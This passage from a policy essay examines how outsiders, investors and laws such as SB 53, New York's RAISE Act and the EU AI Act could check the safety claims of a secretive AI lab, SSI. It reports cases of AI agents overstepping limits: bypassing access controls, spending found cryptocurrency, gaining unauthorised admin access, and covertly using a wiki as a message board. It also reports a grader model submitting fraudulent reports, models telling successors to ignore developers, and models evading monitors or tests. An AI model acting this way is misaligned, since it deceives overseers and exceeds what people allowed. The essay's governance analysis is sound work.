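The argument also fails if a silent lab may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that, in a larger group, half of the labs have no score because they have not yet built anything worth testing, and that their eventual scores will average 3. Labs with a score of 1 or 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for these labs, and the average for all the silent labs is about 2.6. A lab with a score of 1 is then much better off than it was when every lab had a score to publish.

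Both problems apply to SSI, which may be protecting valuable ideas and may have no model worth testing. SSI has kept quiet about nearly everything since its founding, before it had any results to hide, so outsiders can infer little from its silence about what it has found since. Silence would be more suspicious from a lab that normally published safety results but left them out for one model.

SSI might also be unable to prove a good score, because outsiders can't check its scores for a model they can't use. Grossman and Milgrom assume that sellers can't get away with lying, so a careful lab gains less from publishing than their theory implies.

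People may not draw the right conclusion from silence even when they could. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player chose whether to disclose private information to a second player, who had to act either way. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they played repeatedly and received feedback. The amount that informed players withheld was closely related to how they expected the others to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

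This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes outsiders will put pressure on a silent lab. The players needed repeated feedback, but people watching SSI get none because they never find out what it withheld. Professional investors may be harder to fool than the players in this simple game, but they get no feedback on SSI's safety work either. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

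### Nineteen published cases of misbehaviour

A lab can make itself look worse by disclosing more, as OpenAI's record shows. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company's website described 19 cases in which its AI agents had acted without authorisation. In one, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

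Some of the cases involve models that outsiders could not have tested. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, which outsiders could not have discovered.

SSI has published no cases. Comparing 19 with none would wrongly suggest that SSI was safer, which is the mistake many of the players made in the experiment. Published counts of AI incidents depend heavily on who publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, lists 24 incidents collected from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These figures don't show that Anthropic's agents cause seven-eighths of all incidents.

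OpenAI often took months to notice what its agents had done. The four cases it added in October had all happened in June, and it did not know about three of them until August or September. SSI could therefore sincerely report no incidents and still be wrong.

OpenAI's list is also incomplete. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's agents had used the wiki as a message board. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, and OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks. After Reuters revealed it, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This may have been true, but readers could not tell how many similar cases there were.

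Later that month, OpenAI announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag one, and OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases have no deadline. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This is a better promise than a mission statement, because if a three-month-old case leaked, outsiders would know that OpenAI had probably broken it. But OpenAI's managers still make the final decision on what to publish.

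### The case for secrecy

AI labs have good reasons to say little. If a lab explains how it guards its models, it may help thieves steal them or help a misaligned model get past its monitors. Competitors can copy what it publishes, and they may speed up their own internal research if they learn that the lab has moved much of its computing power to such work. SSI says it works on safety and capabilities "in tandem", so a paper about a safety discovery might also help a careless lab build something more powerful. Sutskever has said that he has ideas about how models could learn more efficiently, but that it is no longer possible to talk freely about such things (The Decoder, 2025).

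Sutskever defends the straight shot mainly by arguing that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race", which forces difficult trade-offs on them. A lab that sells nothing can wait until it is ready before releasing anything.

These arguments justify less secrecy than SSI practises. The dangers of theft, racing and misuse are reasons to withhold methods, but knowing who can stop a training run would help a thief very little. A lab can also publish a good deal about how it works without taking on the pressures of selling products.

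Sutskever himself sees the value of showing AI to the public. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is "incomparable" to seeing an AI do it. He now thought it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, because even most people who work on it can't imagine how powerful it will be. He said this might affect SSI's plans.

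He was mainly talking about helping people grasp how powerful AI will be. Patel made a separate argument that is more relevant to checking safety. He said aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason for superintelligence to be different. A lab that works alone has far fewer people to notice its mistakes. The comparison is weaker for failures that nobody would have a chance to correct, which are the ones that worry people most about superintelligence.

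### What a lab could disclose without releasing a model

A lab can give outsiders useful information without selling or showing them a product. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions that developers should answer about the models they use for their own research, training and testing. They sort the questions into four categories and suggest how to protect sensitive information in the answers. The table summarises their proposals, in which "trusted parties" means regulators and independent evaluators.

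| Category | What the lab would report | What could be public | What could go only to trusted parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and how much computing power they use | Test scores, rough figures for computing power and, after a short delay, the model's family | The model's family before that delay, and computing figures that the lab can't summarise safely or that might speed up a race |
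| Usage | What work the models do, how long they run without human steering, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | A general description of the work, such as coding or producing training data | The exact processes that use the models, and how much autonomy they have there |
| Safety measures | How the lab monitors its models, how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misalignment | Alignment training methods, and a general or redacted account of safeguards | Details of monitors and other safeguards that would help someone to evade them |
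| Governance | Which uses the lab forbids, who has access, how it responds to worrying behaviour, and how it reviews its rules | A summary of the rules, and how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and the details of audits |

Charnock and colleagues leave the exact line between public and private to the labs for now. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the lab makes a significant change to how it uses its models. For labs that find the whole list too much, they pick out four questions that they think carry little risk:

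- What worrying behaviour does the lab monitor for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

SSI could answer all four questions without revealing a research idea, although it has no public models and would have to use another company's for the comparison. The second answer would also show whether SSI has anything to test. Outsiders don't know this now, which is one of the main reasons they can't interpret its silence. SSI may have a commercial reason to avoid the second question, though, because investors who have put in billions might not like the answer.

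These reports would still be the lab's own account. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, because a written report remains on record and regulators could use it against them later. A specific answer is riskier to fake than a mission statement. If a lab reports that experts review 90% of changes to its training process and the true figure is 20%, many of its engineers will know. But this risk deters the lab only if an engineer might tell someone outside, or if an outsider might gain access and find out.

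## Can investors check a lab's safety claims, and can others rely on their judgement?

At least one outsider, Nvidia, has seen some of SSI's research. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI and would give the company access to enough hardware to increase its computing power tenfold. Nvidia (2026) said it had entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Nvidia employs people who can judge AI research and it risked its own money, so its investment could be a reason for others to trust SSI.

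### What Nvidia's announcement says

The announcement doesn't say what Nvidia examined. Nvidia's staff may have read papers, watched a demonstration or run a model themselves. Apart from SSI's name and its slogan about building a safe superintelligence, safety comes up only once, where the announcement says SSI has been pursuing research "to unlock a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". That sentence describes a goal and doesn't mention any test. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of Sutskever's past breakthroughs and the new ones he hoped for. Sutskever said the research was "worthy of scaling up". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI made the same point on social media. Both companies vouched for the research's promise, but neither said that Nvidia had checked its safety.

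Neither company announced a sum. Bloomberg first reported the figure of $5 billion, and Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, attributed it to one person briefed on the deal. Two people told her that the deal had come together within weeks. That is long enough to read papers and watch a model work, but it leaves little time to search for behaviour that a model might show only when it detects no monitoring.

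The word "rare" also suggests that few outsiders had seen as much as Nvidia did, possibly not even all the investors who had already put in about $3 billion.

### What investors can ask for

Investors check a company before they buy shares in it, a process called due diligence. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, divide it into financial, legal, operational, technical and market checks. A safety claim would fall mainly under the technical checks, in which specialists assess the company's models and data, and the operational checks, which cover how it manages risk. They also quote an account of the purpose of due diligence, which is to "make the buyer comfortable enough to go through with the deal". An investor can be comfortable with a dangerous technology if it is likely to make money.

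Large investors usually negotiate rights that continue after the deal. They may receive regular financial statements and be able to inspect the company's records, though the standard US venture-capital contract lets a company withhold trade secrets, and an AI lab could claim that its safety results contain some. A board seat gives better access, but directors owe the company confidentiality. A director who saw a worrying test result could argue for a delay in the boardroom but would normally have to keep quiet outside it.

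Investors have more influence if they pay in instalments than if they pay everything on the first day, because they can withhold later payments. Biotechnology investors often release money as a drug passes its trials, and an AI investor could do the same with safety tests. If a lab will receive $5 billion in five equal parts and has to pass a test before each of the last four, $4 billion depends on the first test. Nvidia and SSI haven't said whether their deal includes instalments or conditions.

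### Three conditions that would make a safety claim checkable

A contract could replace SSI's vague promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities with conditions like these:

1. Before any training run that uses more than three times the computing power of the last audited run, the lab gives an outside auditor access to its strongest model, its test records and its staff. The auditor answers questions that the contract lists, such as whether the lab's monitors caught at least 95% of a set of planted rule violations, and sends the answers directly to the investors and a regulator. The lab can't start the run or collect its next instalment until it passes.
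2. The lab spends at least 20% of its computing hours each quarter on safety projects of a kind the contract describes. An outside accountant checks this against the logs of the lab's computers.
3. The lab reports, within ten days of discovering it, any case in which a model evaded a monitor or entered a system without permission. Each quarter, the chief executive signs a statement that the list is complete.

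A lab that used ten times as much computing power in its next training run would trigger the first condition. That condition is the only one of the three that involves testing a model, so it is the most vulnerable to a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

The second measures effort and can't show that the effort worked. It would still stop a lab from quietly moving its chips to other projects, and Sutskever has reason to value that protection. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised the Superalignment team he helped lead a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it.

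The third depends on the lab noticing what its models do, and OpenAI sometimes took months to notice. Its main advantage is legal, because a signed statement that the list is complete is much easier to prove false than a slogan.

These conditions would protect the public only if investors enforced them, and investors can waive them. They would be most tempted to do so when a rival was close to overtaking the lab, which is also when the lab would be most tempted to rush. Sending the audit to a regulator would help. So would publishing the conditions, since outsiders could then ask whether the lab had met them.

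### Is an investment evidence of safety?

An investment is evidence that a lab is careful only to the extent that the investor would have turned down a careless one. Suppose half of all promising labs are careful, and an investor who looks mainly at capability funds 80% of the careful labs and 70% of the careless ones. An outsider who learns that this investor has backed one of these labs should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to about 53%.

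Investors have little reason to be stricter, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose cutting back on safety work raises a lab's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and success would be worth $100 billion to its investors. The investors gain $2 billion on average. If the same decision adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that costs everyone else $10 trillion, other people lose $100 billion on average. The disaster would wipe out the investors' stake, but an ordinary failure would too. Tomei and colleagues make the same point about the formula they use for an investment's value, which is its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty. The expected return leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it.

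Tomei and colleagues nevertheless argue that companies that reduce their risks can attract capital on better terms, and that competitors will then copy them. This is plausible for risks that cost the company itself money. Their example is BP, which lost $105 billion, or 55% of its market value, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Its investors then pressed it to disclose more about its risks. But they did so after 4.9 million barrels of oil had entered the Gulf of Mexico, so the case is a poor model for accidents that must not happen even once.

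Nvidia also has a reason to invest that is unrelated to SSI's research. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* notes that the deal helps Nvidia fend off Google as a rival supplier. Nvidia made a similar agreement in March 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, another startup with a founder from OpenAI, according to 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*.

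A chipmaker can also recover part of such an investment. If it puts $5 billion into a lab, and the lab spends $4 billion of that on hardware that cost the chipmaker $1 billion to make, the chipmaker's net outlay is $2 billion and it still owns all the shares it bought. This discount disappears if the chipmaker could have sold the same hardware to someone else, which is more likely when chips are scarce. When it has no other buyer, a chipmaker can sensibly back a lab that an ordinary investor would reject.

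Several investors are better evidence than one if each has looked for itself. In the example with the 80% and 70% rates, three investors who decided independently would raise the chance that the lab is careful to about 60%. If the second and third invested because the first had, the chance would stay at 53%. Economists call this copying an information cascade, and it can be rational for each investor, because earlier investors may have had useful information. SSI's backers include well-known firms such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, but outsiders can't tell how many of them examined any research.

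### What Theranos's investors missed

Theranos, a private Silicon Valley company, shows how much money investors can put into a technical claim they haven't tested. It said its portable analyser could run a comprehensive range of blood tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In March 2018, the US investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), charged the company, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani with fraud. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) says they raised more than $700 million from investors.

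The SEC's complaint alleged that Theranos's analyser could perform only "a small number of tests" and that the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, according to BioCentury's *SEC charges Theranos with fraud*. BioSpace's *Theranos’ Elizabeth Holmes Charged with Fraud* reported that the company also made false claims about its work with the Department of Defense and its status with the US drug regulator. The SEC said that Theranos told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue for 2014 but took in little more than $100,000.

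Theranos and Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A second jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

Evidence at Holmes's trial showed why the investors' checks had failed. One witness, who had handled a $100 million investment for the family of Betsy DeVos, said they had worried that Theranos wouldn't invite them to invest again if they asked too many questions. Any lab that grants "rare access" to its research can discourage investors' questions in the same way. Holmes also admitted that she had put the logos of two drug companies on reports about the technology, making it look as if they had endorsed it. This is a good reason to have an auditor send its findings directly to investors.

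Nothing public suggests that SSI has lied to anyone. It has also promised much less than Theranos did, and Nvidia knows far more about AI than most of Theranos's backers knew about blood tests. But SSI's investors have a harder claim to check, because there is no equivalent of a routine blood test for whether a new kind of AI is safe. Anyone could have checked Theranos's analyser by sending a second sample from the same patient to an ordinary laboratory. Theranos also had patients and doctors who could notice odd results, but the public learned little about the problem until the Wall Street Journal investigated in 2015.

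### When is a false safety claim securities fraud?

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, applies to private fundraising as well as to listed shares. Investors who sue under it must show that someone made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They must also show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they relied on it when they bought or sold shares and lost money as a result. The SEC can bring a case without proving reliance or loss.

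Safety is probably material to SSI's investors, since a safe superintelligence is the only product it plans to make. Much then depends on how specific the lab's safety claims were.

| What a lab tells its investors | Is it fraud if the lab is in fact unsafe? |
|---|---|
| "Our safety will always remain ahead" | Very unlikely, because courts regard vague optimism as something no reasonable investor relies on |
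| "We believe our model is aligned" | Yes if the speaker doesn't believe it, and possibly if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine it |
| "Outside testers found that our model never evaded its monitors", when nobody had tested it | Yes, if the speaker knew |
| Nothing about a test that the model failed | Usually not, unless the omission makes something else the lab said misleading |

The answer on opinions follows the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, which concerned documents for public share offerings but which lower courts have since applied to Rule 10b-5. The answer on silence follows the Court's 2024 decision in *Macquarie*. Together, the decisions make it legally safer for a lab to be vague or say nothing than to make the specific claims outsiders need. The SEC made a similar distinction when it charged Theranos, warning innovators that describing their hopes for a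 technology is no substitute for being honest with investors about what it can do now (Fortune, 2018). SSI's public promise is almost entirely about the future.

Regulators have used these laws against companies that exaggerated their claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private company that had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app. He had told investors that the app's AI completed purchases without human help. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers placed the orders by hand.

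The Nate case shows that staying private wouldn't protect a lab that lied to its investors. But in that case, investigators could count the orders people had placed by hand. Proving that a lab's model was misaligned would be much harder, and proving that its founder knew would be harder still. These laws would put a lab at real risk if it invented a test result, but at almost none if it sincerely overestimated its own safety.

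The rule also allows only people who bought or sold the shares to sue, so someone harmed by an unsafe model would have to rely on another law.

### What a public listing adds

A company that sells shares to the general public has to publish much more. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026, published the statement in October and listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a registration statement contains a materially false claim, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated carefully, so they have a strong reason to check the company's claims.

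Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages on risks in Anthropic's 335-page document, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Some of the risks described are specific. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight.

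The admissions about Anthropic's own precautions are more useful for judging its safety claims. The company says its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, it also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter because US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

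Still, companies write these warnings largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list of risks doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous or more honest than its rivals. The warnings quoted here give no probabilities or failure rates, and they concern harm to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues for a second AI prospectus for the public.

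Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down even the danger it mentions. He points out that it raises the risk to humanity only briefly and doesn't present the concern as the company's own. ABC News quotes the key sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Mowshowitz's criticism is fair, since Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a figure Nolan also cites. An investor who read only that sentence would have little idea that the chief executive thought the risk was so high.

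The filing is most informative about who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the directors through a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents these arrangements as a way to commit the company to safety while letting investors profit. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. This gives outsiders a reason to rely less on the trust to restrain the founders.

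A stock market listing would force SSI to disclose who, if anyone, could overrule Sutskever. It could list without a product, since biotechnology companies often do so years before they have anything to sell. But companies list mainly to raise money, and SSI has raised billions without publishing a prospectus.

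## What must a lab without a product disclose by law?

Securities law mainly protects people who buy shares. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws that make AI developers disclose safety information for the benefit of the wider public.

A hypothetical lab can illustrate what these laws require. It has 50 staff and no revenue, and all of its staff and computers are in California. It has done one large training run, which used 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, and only its own researchers use the model. The lab resembles SSI, although the public doesn't know whether SSI has trained a model that large.

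### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws, has the text. The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The hypothetical lab used three times as many, so it qualifies.

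Most of SB 53's disclosure duties, however, apply only to a "large frontier developer". To count as large, a developer and its affiliates (companies that control it, or that it controls) must together have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The hypothetical lab had no revenue, and neither the billions from its investors nor its spending on computing power affects whether it counts as large. SB 53 doesn't define revenue, so someone might argue that interest on the investors' money counts, but even $8 billion earning 4% would bring in only $320 million a year.

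The lab is therefore not subject to the two duties that would reveal the most to outsiders. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from using its own models in-house. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

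SB 53 places three duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. One is to publish a short report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. The hypothetical lab hasn't done that, and it could even let an outside tester evaluate the model without triggering the duty. If the lab did release the model, it would have to list facts such as the supported languages and intended uses, but a developer of its size could leave out its safety results.

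The lab must also report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is narrow. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

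An incident that causes no physical harm can still be reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The case of the unreleased models that reportedly wrote misleading accounts of their reasoning for their monitors might qualify. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not, if the model hurt nobody and did not try to deceive its developer. The lab itself decides whether an incident qualifies, and it can do so only if it notices the deception.

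The third duty is the most relevant to safety claims. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban covers statements to the public as well as to investors. SB 53 exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A founder who sincerely called a model safe without ever testing it might struggle to meet the second condition. But SSI's promise to keep safety ahead is probably too vague to break this rule.

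If the hypothetical lab broke these rules, it would face no fine under SB 53. The office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the act's civil penalty as a source of accountability, but the attorney general can seek the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, only from a large frontier developer. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general might try California's general law against unlawful business practices, though a court would have to accept that approach. Employees who assess these risks can sue if the lab punishes them for reporting a violation, even at small labs.

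SB 53 also requires very little checking. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the act doesn't make anyone responsible for verifying a developer's summaries. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill says that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information.

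### Could California close the revenue gap?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must also ensure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A lab with billions of dollars from investors is well-resourced in any ordinary sense, so the department has good grounds to recommend a test based on funding or spending. The legislature would still have to adopt it.

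Which companies SB 53 should cover is still an open question. In *Trust but Verify: Implementing Frontier AI Policy in California and Beyond*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count it among the decisions that will shape how the act works for years. They say the act is meant to solve an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence about AI risks, but it produces almost none about a rich lab that sells nothing.

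Newsom has since proposed going much further. In September, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he had told state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after vetoing a tougher bill. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors without human input.

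These rules would apply to the hypothetical lab long before it released anything. But they are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have a large say in whether they become law.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53. The text from the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue test and ban on false statements as SB 53.

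The hypothetical lab has no obligations under New York's act, which covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the lab opened a New York office and its staff worked on the model there, it would have to report critical safety incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had happened. California allows 15 days. Even then, New York's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large developers.

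New York does more than California to find out who the large developers are. They must file a statement with the new office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. A private company must list every owner with a stake of 5% or more. A regulator would want to know who owns SSI, but a lab without revenue doesn't have to file.

The amendments added the revenue test. The bill the legislature first passed classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The hypothetical lab would probably have met that test. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 3 × 10^26 operations takes about 208 million chip-hours and costs roughly $400 million. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes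 Hochul's complaint that the earlier bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair reason to define duties more precisely, but it doesn't explain why revenue is a better measure of danger than the size of a training programme.

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

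### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for the most powerful models. It treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The hypothetical lab's training run used thirty times that. A developer that comes under these rules must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

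It is much less clear that these rules apply to a model that never leaves the building. They cover general-purpose models that a developer "places on the market" in the EU, which normally means supplying them to someone else. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a route by which internal use could count:

1. The Act also applies to AI systems, and a developer can put a system into service "for own use".
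2. A lab that uses a model in-house nearly always builds it into a system, by giving it tools and access to the lab's computers.
3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, says that a model should count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

The argument is plausible, but recitals only guide how courts read a law and don't bind them. Recital 97 also supports both sides, because under it models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it excludes models that developers use only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

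The hypothetical lab would probably say that everything it does is research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper suggest that this may not cover internal deployment, because the exemption describes work done before any use. Another exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it is meant for things like deliberately flawed models that safety researchers study, and that using AI to speed up commercial development shouldn't qualify. SSI intends to have a product eventually, so its work would look commercial on this view. But it would have a better case for exemption than a company using an in-house model to help build a product for release next month.

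The argument doesn't affect the hypothetical lab, which has no duty to notify the Commission because it doesn't supply or use its model in the EU. The argument would matter a great deal if the lab opened an office in Paris and researchers there used the model.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. Its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They also write a detailed report on each model. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report must describe the model's "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", which is what outsiders want to know about an internal system.

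However, the report is due only when a developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal systems, regulators would mainly receive the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97, because a model that counts as placed on the market should need a detailed report as well. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a secretive lab may decide that it doesn't have to file a report, even if more cautious labs do.

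The main change in 2026 came in August, when, under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab without revenue, the limit is €15 million, which is about 4% of the estimated cost of the hypothetical training run.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared how these laws and a proposed federal one deal with internal deployment. They found three gaps, some of which matter much more than others for a small lab without sales.

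Laws are often unclear about whether they cover a lab's internal use of its models. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 US and European legal texts in 2025 and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could extend beyond public or commercial release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not allow that reading, because they define deployment as supply to a third party and deal with internal use separately. Both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines "extensively", so a company could run a model for months and classify that use as testing. The hypothetical lab is exempt from this requirement in any case, because the revenue test excludes it.

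Another gap is that the laws rely on checks at particular moments, while internal models change all the time. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may have very different abilities, but the company may have had nothing to disclose if it judged each small change immaterial. This gap matters least to the hypothetical lab at present, because the lab files no assessments that could go out of date, but it would matter as soon as legislators required them.

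The last gap is that regulators don't know which systems exist. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator needs to know how much computing power a lab has used to tell whether the law applies, but can't demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. New York's register covers large developers but doesn't list their internal models, and California has no register. The hypothetical lab has legal duties as a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that its training run took place.

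The revenue test and regulators' ignorance of which labs exist are therefore the biggest problems for checking this lab. The second will be harder to fix, because a legislature can change the revenue threshold in one sentence, but to find labs that would rather stay hidden it needs registration, a penalty for failing to register, and some way to discover who hasn't registered.

Kwon and Casper consider several remedies without choosing between them. Duties could depend on how a company uses a system, such as whether it relies on the system's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That would target the risk well, but regulators would have to rely on the company's own description. A limit on the total computing power that a model uses while running would be easier to verify, though it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could also require continuous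 logs that they can inspect, or the test data behind each summary.

The simplest remedy for the hypothetical lab would be to require every developer, whatever its revenue, to register when it starts a training run above 10^26 operations. This might still miss SSI, because Sutskever's ideas about more efficient learning could let it build a very capable system without reaching the threshold.

### Federal rules and proposals

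No US federal law specifically requires the hypothetical lab to report on the safety of its model. The federal government's influence over AI companies grew a good deal in 2026, but most of it depends on a company wanting to release something.

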